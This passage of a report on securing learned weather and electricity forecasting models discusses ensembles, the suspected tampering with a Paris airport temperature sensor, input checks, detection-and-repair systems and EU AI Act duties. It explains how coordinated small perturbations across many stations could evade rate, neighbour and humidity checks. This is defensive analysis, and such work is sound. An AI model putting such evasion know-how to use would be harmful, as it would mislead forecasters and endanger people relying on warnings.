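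Smoothing is more feasible for these models than for global weather models, because they have far fewer inputs and run quickly. For a model with 96 inputs and σ = 0.1 standard deviations, smoothing could certify the forecast against changes of about 0.005 standard deviations per input at the 0.5σ level. Those changes are still small, and 2,000 runs per forecast would be expensive for a paid service.

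### When an ensemble helps

Combining several models protects against weaknesses that they do not share. For example, an attacker who can change every input by 0.02 can move the output of a linear model with 10,000 weights of +0.01 or −0.01 by 2.0. If five such models have unrelated signs, their weights partly cancel in the average, and even an attacker who knows all five models can move the average by only about 0.75. The attacker can still move it by 2.0 if all five have the same signs.

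The first case resembles blind spots that arise by chance in training, and the second a fragile but useful pattern that every model learns from the same data. An ensemble therefore helps most with the blind spots. Training five copies of one design on one archive may leave their shared weaknesses almost unchanged.

The evidence on how much forecasting models share weaknesses is mixed. Su and colleagues found that separate perturbations that doubled TimesNet's error had almost no effect on three other networks. But an attacker can also compute one perturbation on several models at once. Elsayed and colleagues did this with ten image classifiers, and the results also fooled networks they had not used. A fair test of an ensemble has to attack its combined forecast, because attacking one member and measuring the error of the average makes almost any ensemble look robust.

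Most weather ensembles are not designed to make forecasts less sensitive to input changes. GenCast's members all come from one model, so they share its parameters and weaknesses. The attack by Imgrund and colleagues succeeded against the median of five members, and a larger GenCast ensemble would probably not have stopped it.

NOAA's HGEFS is more promising because half of its 62 members come from a physics-based model. If an attack raised the wind by 20 metres per second in all the learned members and none of the others, the ensemble average would still rise by 10 metres per second, but the forecasts would split into two clearly separate groups. An operator who looked only at the average would miss the split. Nobody has yet shown that the physics-based members would stay unaffected.

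For ordinary faults, giving the members of an ensemble different inputs matters more than giving them different designs. Suppose one solar model uses satellite images, another uses live panel output and a third uses a weather forecast. If one feed fails, the median forecast stays within the range of the other two models' forecasts. If all three models use the same satellite images, a fault in those images can move every forecast in the same direction, and their close agreement will make the wrong answer look reliable.

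## Checking inputs and running the system

On the evening of 15 April 2026, the temperature reading at Paris Charles de Gaulle Airport rose from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes. The French weather service, Météo-France, suspects that someone tampered with its equipment. Even a robust model loses accuracy if its inputs are false enough, so an operator also has to check the inputs and decide beforehand what to do when a check fails.

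### The Paris temperature sensor

The highest reading earlier that day had been 18.8 °C, in the late afternoon. Humidity fell sharply as the temperature jumped, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. The spike was brief. The Spokesman-Review's *France investigates temperature spikes that led to big payouts on Polymarket* gives readings of 61 °F (about 16 °C) at 9 p.m., 72 °F (about 22 °C) at 9.30 and 61 °F again at 10. A smaller jump of about 4 °C had occurred on the evening of 6 April.

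Each spike set that day's highest temperature, which traders on Polymarket, an online prediction market, were betting on. Bets on the two days totaled about $1.4 million, and the volume on each day was more than double the usual. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that one user won $14,000 on the first day and one won $20,000 on the second, both by betting on 22 °C. According to NPR (2026), a trader deleted their account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause.

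Members of Infoclimat, a French climate association, noticed both spikes and alerted Météo-France. So did Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who had set his phone to warn him of extreme swings. His company certifies insurance policies that pay out based on the station's readings. Météo-France then examined the station and filed a complaint with the airport police. It told DL News that it had physical findings from one instrument as well as the sensor data. People on weather forums suggested that someone had used a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer, but nobody has confirmed either.

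The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May and gave it to OFAC, the French office for combating cybercrime. *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a notice from the French gambling regulator ANJ, says only that weather sensors "may have been hacked". ANJ ordered internet providers to block Polymarket on 16 July, partly because people could manipulate some of the bets (Kar-Gupta, *France blocks access to Polymarket website*, 2026). Polymarket responded that it was in dialogue with the cybercrime unit. On 21 August, it announced a legal challenge to the block (Polymarket, 2026).

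The bets depended on the recorded temperature, so whoever raised the reading was not attacking a forecasting model and needed no model, gradient or knowledge of how forecasts work. But the case suggests that some people will alter a weather observation for around $20,000, even at an airport where pilots and air traffic controllers rely on it.

### Three checks on the readings

A rate-of-change check flags a reading that has changed too much in a short time. With an illustrative limit of 3 °C in 15 minutes, it would have flagged both Paris spikes. It would also flag some real weather, because cold air rushing out of a thunderstorm can lower the temperature by several degrees within minutes, so the operator needs other evidence before discarding a flagged reading.

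Comparing a sensor with nearby stations can reveal a suspect reading. Hallali described the first spike as "an isolated jump, at one single station". Suppose a station a few kilometres away read 16.5 °C when the airport sensor reached 21.9 °C, and the difference between the two normally has a standard deviation of 0.7 °C. The 5.4 °C gap would be nearly eight standard deviations.

The reported sharp drop in humidity fits local heating of the sensor better than a false temperature in a database. Warm air can hold more water vapour, so heating the air around a sensor without adding moisture lowers the relative humidity. Assuming the humidity started at 60%, heating the air from 16.9 to 21.9 °C would reduce it to about 44%. If someone had changed only the temperature value in a file, the recorded humidity would have stayed at 60%, and the dew point calculated from the two values would have risen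 from about 9 to 14 °C.

Suppose an intruder raises the readings of 100 stations in a region by 0.3 °C, steadily over six hours. The table shows the same checks applied to both cases, using invented limits and the invented neighbour and humidity values above.

| Check | Limit | Paris, 15 April | 100 stations raised together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature change in 15 minutes | 3 °C | 5.0 °C | About 0.01 °C |
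| Extra difference from a neighbour | 2.1 °C | 5.4 °C | 0 °C, or 0.3 °C at the edge of the region |
| Fall in relative humidity in 15 minutes | 10 percentage points | About 16 points | Less than 0.1 points |

The coordinated change passes all three checks easily but may harm a forecast more. If each thermometer has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, the average of 100 thermometers has an error of only about 0.03 °C. By moving every station by no more than its usual error, the intruder has therefore moved the regional average by ten times the usual error of that average.

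A check on the regional average could find this, but it needs a reliable baseline. Mahendran and colleagues suggest statistical tests for shifts in the input data, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If temperatures in the region normally vary with a standard deviation of 8 °C, a shift of 0.3 °C produces a gap of only about 0.015. The test would need about 8,000 independent readings to detect it at the usual 5% significance level.

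Comparing readings with a short forecast can reveal much smaller shifts than comparing them with the historical distribution. Suppose the forecast error for the regional average has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. One comparison could not reveal a shift of 0.3 °C. But if the errors were independent, the average of 16 comparisons, made every six hours for four days, would have a standard error of about 0.125 °C, and the shift would start to become detectable. However, each new forecast would start from an analysis that already contained the false readings, so the forecast would gradually move towards them and the difference would shrink.

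An attacker could heat one thermometer with a hairdryer, but changing the readings from 100 thermometers would require breaking into the network or database that collects them. A digital signature on each message would reveal a change made after the message left the station, but a heated sensor sends a correctly signed message containing a false temperature. Operators therefore need fences and cameras to help protect the sensors, as well as signatures and access controls to help protect the network.

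### Data assimilation as a filter

Data assimilation gives some protection because it weighs every observation against a short forecast and against the other observations. In the earlier example with one thermometer, whose error variance was three times the forecast's, the thermometer received a quarter of the weight. If n such thermometers all measure the same regional temperature, the weights are

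each thermometer: 1/(n + 3), all thermometers together: n/(n + 3)

With 100 thermometers, each gets a weight of 1/103, so a false rise of 5 °C at one station would raise the analysis by only about 0.05 °C, even if the quality checks missed it. A coordinated false rise of 0.3 °C at all 100 stations would raise it by about 0.29 °C, which is about six times as much, although the change at each station is only about a seventeenth as large.

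The formula treats the thermometers' errors as independent, so their agreement counts as strong evidence. Some real errors are shared, especially among readings from one satellite, so forecasting centres often discard part of such data or assume larger errors for it. These precautions also limit how much one satellite's operator could influence the forecast, but they offer less protection against an intruder who alters sources that the centre regards as unrelated.

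A model such as ECMWF's experimental AI-DOP, which forecasts directly from observations, lacks this filter. It does not explicitly compare observations with a short forecast or use stated error variances to weight each source. The model may learn from past data to give noisy instruments less weight, but its training data contain mostly ordinary errors, so it is unlikely to learn how to treat a coordinated change. It also produces no analysis that forecasters could inspect or another model could start from.

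The operator can still check each raw reading, and can keep running data assimilation separately to look for observations that disagree with it. One advantage of direct forecasting, according to Mahendran and colleagues, is that methods for explaining a model's output could measure the influence of individual observations. In AIFS, these methods can only trace the output back to values on the grid. If a forecast hurricane depended almost entirely on one satellite, an investigator would know to check that satellite's data. Mahendran and colleagues also warn that a small input change can alter an explanation completely while hardly affecting the forecast, so an attacker might be able to mislead the investigator.

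### Comparing with a physics-based forecast

When a learned model forecasts a dangerous storm, a forecasting centre can run a physics-based model as a check. If the storm appears only because of a fault in the learned model, the physics-based model should not forecast it, and the centre can hold back the warning while staff investigate.

If a centre runs its physics-based model only to confirm forecasts of dangerous weather, this check will not catch an attack that hides a storm. In the GenCast test with Cyclone Amphan, the attacked forecast had no rain in the target region, so it would not have triggered the check.

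Running both models every time solves this problem, because the physics-based forecast would show a storm that the learned one lacked. ECMWF and NOAA already run both. But a centre that kept its physics-based model only as a check would give up nearly all the computing time that a learned model saves.

Running the physics-based model for all forecasts of dangerous weather and a random tenth of the others would take less computing. A single forecast that hides a storm would then have a 10% chance of being checked. If the attacker has to hide the storm in four successive forecasts, the chance that at least one is checked rises to 34%. That may be enough to discourage a trader, but it is a poor safeguard for a city in the path of a cyclone. Running a coarser physics-based model every time would probably be better, since the centre only needs to see that a large storm is missing.

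The software can also alert a forecaster when a new forecast differs sharply from an earlier one, which doesn't require running another model. For example, Tuesday's forecast might show a cyclone reaching the coast on Friday, while Wednesday's shows no cyclone. Forecasts sometimes change abruptly for legitimate reasons, so some alerts will be false. An attacker could avoid the alert by starting before the cyclone first appears in the forecast, but would have to maintain the deception for longer.

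All of these comparisons fail if the physics-based model responds to the false data the same way the learned one does. A forecast from another centre helps only to the extent that it uses different observations or processes them differently.

### Automatic detection and repair

Electricity forecasts often have to go out before anyone has time to look at the data. Shi and colleagues built a system for this situation that detects suspicious demand readings, repairs them and keeps records for later investigation.

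Since the outcome is not yet known, the detector hides the later part of the input, forecasts it from the earlier readings, and compares the forecast with the hidden readings. Six small models each score one kind of evidence, such as the statistics of the forecast or its mismatch with the hidden readings. A seventh model combines the scores and accepts or rejects the input.

In a comparison of ways to combine the scores, the best method used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good decisions. It caught 96.2% of attacked inputs and wrongly rejected 2.2% of clean ones. An ordinary neural network that combined the same evidence wrongly rejected 3.4% of clean inputs, and a simple majority vote wrongly rejected 10.8%. Reinforcement learning gave a fairly small improvement over the ordinary network. All these figures come from attacks that did not adapt to the detector.

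To repair a rejected input, the system finds the most similar window among up to 10,000 clean ones from the same customer's history. It then separates the suspect readings into slow and fast variations, and shrinks the fast ones by the amounts that bring the readings closest to the old window. It does not replace the new readings with the old ones, because that would erase a real change in demand. If even the best match is too different, the system instead uses a persistence forecast, which assumes that recent demand will continue.

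Shi and colleagues count a repair as harmful if it increases the forecast error by more than 1%. Allowing the system to abandon repairs reduced the share of harmful ones from 5.4% to 2.1%. The next table shows how much the results depend on the available customer history.

| Past data available | Rejected inputs repaired | Reduction in input error | Harmful repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same customer and season | 94.2% | 61.8% | 2.1% |
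| Another customer | 78.4% | 45.6% | 6.8% |
| Same customer, different season | 72.6% | 42.8% | 8.4% |
| Rare events | 55.1% | 29.4% | 9.7% |

Repair works worst in unusual conditions, when a bad forecast does the most harm. The percentage reductions also don't show how far the repaired readings were from the true values. On one dataset, repair reduced the relative squared error of inputs attacked with DGA from 2.42 to 1.58. A flat line at the window's true average would have an error of 1, so the repaired readings were on average less accurate than that.

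The effect on forecasts was better but depended on the model. In the same test, using a similar measure, the distance between Time-LLM's forecasts and those it made from clean inputs fell from 0.83 to 0.42, while for TimesFM it fell only from 0.66 to 0.59. An operator should judge a repair by the forecast it produces rather than by how clean the input looks.

Detection and repair together took 8 milliseconds on average and 14.5 at worst. Shi and colleagues compare this with an industry standard's 16-millisecond limit for control messages. That limit includes the time to send the message, so the slowest case leaves only 1.5 milliseconds for transmission.

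The audit part of the system uses a language-model agent, Claude Code, to search device logs for signs of an attack. The agent has to cite the log entries behind each suspicion, and a person decides what to do. With a few worked examples in its instructions, the agent detected 77.8% of the attacks in a simulated power grid. However, it had a list of the four possible attack types, which a real investigator would not have.

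A simpler part of the design, a record of every input window, would be useful to almost any operator. The record holds an identifier, a hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the data), the detector's scores, any repair, the forecasts before and after that repair, and the operator's final action. After a bad forecast, staff can use it to find out whether the original reading was wrong or the repair made it wrong.

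### An operating procedure

An operator should set the pass criteria for a new model before seeing its results. The utility in the earlier cost example might require that the model's error on clean inputs be at most 2% above the current model's, that its error under every fault in the maintenance log be lower than that of a forecast repeating last week's demand, and that no attack within the threat model cost more than 10,000 euros an hour. The attack test needs the adaptive search and repeated starts described earlier. The new model can then run beside the old one for several weeks, without anyone acting on its forecasts. Mahendran and colleagues also recommend red-teaming, in which staff or contractors simulate attacks on the whole system.

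#### Alarms and their false-alarm rate

The number of false alarms depends on how many readings the software checks. Suppose 200 stations each send a reading every ten minutes, for a total of 28,800 a day. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a limit of three standard deviations gives about 78 false alarms a day, while a limit of five gives about one every two months. Real weather errors include more extremes than a normal distribution predicts, so the operator should count the alarms on a year of archived data instead of relying on this calculation.

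Raising the alarm limit reduces the work for staff but lets an attacker make a larger change unnoticed. The operator should repeat the attack search with the alarm included, then choose the limit by weighing the damage that undetected attacks can still do against the number of alarms staff can investigate. Requiring two checks to fail at the same time also reduces false alarms, though by less than multiplying their false-alarm rates suggests, because a thunderstorm can trip both the rate-of-change check and the neighbour check.

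Even a detector with a low error rate can overwhelm staff with false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a detector with the rates Shi and colleagues report examines 10,000 windows a day, one of which is under attack. It will probably catch that one, but it will also reject about 220 clean windows. Staff who have investigated 200 false alarms may not look carefully at the next alarm. Automatic repair or a fallback can handle most alarms, so people review only those that would change an important decision.

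#### The fallback forecast

A fallback protects the operator only if it does not depend on the suspect data. A persistence forecast that starts from the rejected readings carries their error forward, much as the forecaster that repeats the last reading did in the TS-Fault tests. A persistence forecast should therefore start from the last readings that passed the checks. The operator can also fall back on the previous forecast, a physics-based forecast or a model that uses different feeds.

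The operator also needs to know how much less accurate the fallback is than the main model. In a hypothetical example, the main model has an average error of 30 MW, which rises to 200 MW when its input is false, and the fallback has an average error of 60 MW. Switching to the fallback after an alarm lowers the error by 140 MW if the alarm is real and raises it by 30 MW if it is not. Switching therefore reduces the expected error when the chance of a false input exceeds 30/(30 + 140), or about 18%. With one real alarm for every 220 false ones, switching automatically each time would increase the total error, so this operator needs a more selective alarm or a better fallback.

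For the same reason, the fallback should run regularly even when it isn't needed. Software left unused for a year may have lost one of its own data feeds.

#### Human review

Each alarm needs a named person, a deadline and a default action. For example, if a forecast goes out at noon and the duty forecaster has not resolved an alarm by 11.30, the fallback could go out automatically. Without a default, the suspect forecast may go out because time ran out. The forecaster should see the raw readings, the neighbouring stations, the previous forecast and the reason for the alarm, and should record why they accepted or rejected the data.

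Outsiders also need a way to report problems. In the Paris case, volunteers and a private meteorologist noticed the problem and told Météo-France. Users of the data can also protect themselves by treating a record-setting reading as provisional for a few hours. A bet or an insurance payment can usually wait while someone compares the reading with one from another station, but this would not help a forecast due in ten minutes.

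#### Testing again after a change

Some learned models lost accuracy after ECMWF's upgrade in May 2026, although the models themselves had not changed. An operator therefore has to repeat the acceptance tests when a supplier changes its data, as well as after retraining its own model. A replacement sensor, a new rule for filling gaps or a different type of processor can also affect forecasts. Suppliers should have to announce such changes in advance and provide sample data.

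Perturbations from previous tests make a quick first check, because a new model may share the old one's weaknesses. If they no longer work, the tester still has to search for new ones, since the new model may have different weaknesses. The tester also has to re-estimate the false-alarm rate, because a limit that produced two alarms a day may produce 50 if the new feed is slightly noisier.

### What the EU AI Act requires

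Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree. Its fourth paragraph covers errors and faults, and mentions backup plans as one way to achieve robustness. The fifth covers attacks and, as quoted by Mahendran and colleagues, requires providers' measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause a mistake, among other threats. The full text adds "where appropriate". It doesn't specify how large an input change a system must withstand or how much error is acceptable under attack, so providers have to decide what to test and justify the choice.

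These duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amending law called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed the duties for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

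Most forecasting probably falls outside the high-risk category. Mahendran and colleagues write that the Act does not specifically regulate weather forecasting, because national governments are responsible for issuing weather warnings and advice. Annex III does not list models that forecast share prices for trading firms either.

The classification is less clear for electricity and road traffic. Annex III includes AI that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. A demand forecast used only to decide how much power a utility buys is probably not a safety component. It is much more likely to count as one if software uses it to disconnect customers automatically to protect the grid from overload. Both systems could use the same model, so the provider has to base the classification on how the forecast is used.

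The Act encourages voluntary codes of conduct for systems outside the high-risk rules. Mahendran and colleagues recommend that meteorological organisations write such codes and include cybersecurity and human oversight. A voluntary code could be more useful than the general wording of Article 15 if it specified the tests, for example by requiring an adaptive attack and a published false-alarm rate.

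### Should forecasting centres wait?

Imgrund and colleagues argue that forecasting centres should delay large-scale use of learned weather models unless they can fully trust their data sources. They reason that no such model is certifiably robust and that their statistical test rarely detected the attack on GenCast. Mahendran and colleagues also take that attack seriously, but they recommend monitoring and testing instead of a delay, and note that nobody has observed such an attack in operation.

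The lack of observed attacks is not very reassuring. ECMWF had been running AIFS operationally for only about 11 months when the white paper appeared in February 2026. Even if ECMWF would have noticed every attack, seeing none in 11 months is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about three a year. It might also fail to notice some attacks, since a forecast that misses a storm because of altered data looks much like one that misses it for ordinary reasons.

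The Paris case, two months later, weakens the argument that such manipulation is only theoretical. It makes the financial motive more credible, but it provides no evidence that anyone can coordinate small changes across many sources and predict their effect on a model, which is the difficult part. A trader who wants to move electricity prices would need that ability, as would a government that wants to hide a storm from another country, though the government might already operate a satellite.

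It is unrealistic to require full trust in the data, because forecasts depend on satellites from many countries, some of them rivals. Physics-based models use the same satellites, so a centre that waited for complete trust would have to stop issuing those forecasts too. Mahendran and colleagues reply that finding a harmful perturbation for a physics-based model would take an infeasible amount of time and computing. This seems too confident, since forecasting centres already compute fast-growing perturbations of such models for their ensembles. A state with a supercomputer might be able to find a harmful one, though the search would certainly be harder than with a published neural network.

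Of the 2022 heat records that Wessel and colleagues studied, far fewer fell outside the range of the learned ensembles than outside that of ECMWF's uncorrected physics-based ensemble. A centre that held off using learned models because of a possible attack would lose that improvement every summer, even if no attack ever came.

Adding a learned model is much less dangerous than removing the systems that can check it. ECMWF and NOAA run learned models beside physics-based ones, so their forecasters can see when the two disagree. Delaying this use would deprive forecasters of a second forecast and add very little protection. The argument for delay is much stronger when a centre plans to retire its physics-based model, or to issue warnings from a model that skips data assimilation and has no independent forecast beside it. Before either step, the centre could carry out the missing experiment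 by running its physics-based model on GenCast's altered analyses to see whether the resulting forecast would have revealed a problem.
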